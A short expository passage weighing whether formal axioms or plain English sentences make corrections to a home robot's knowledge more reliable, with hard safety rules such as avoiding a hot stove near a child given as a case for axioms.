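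Owners would benefit from formal entries if corrections to them were more reliable than corrections to English sentences, even if the robot's everyday help were no better. If the English sentences worked equally well, designers would have less reason to write axioms for a home robot. They might still want axioms for a few rules the robot must never break, such as keeping away from a hot stove while a child is beside it.
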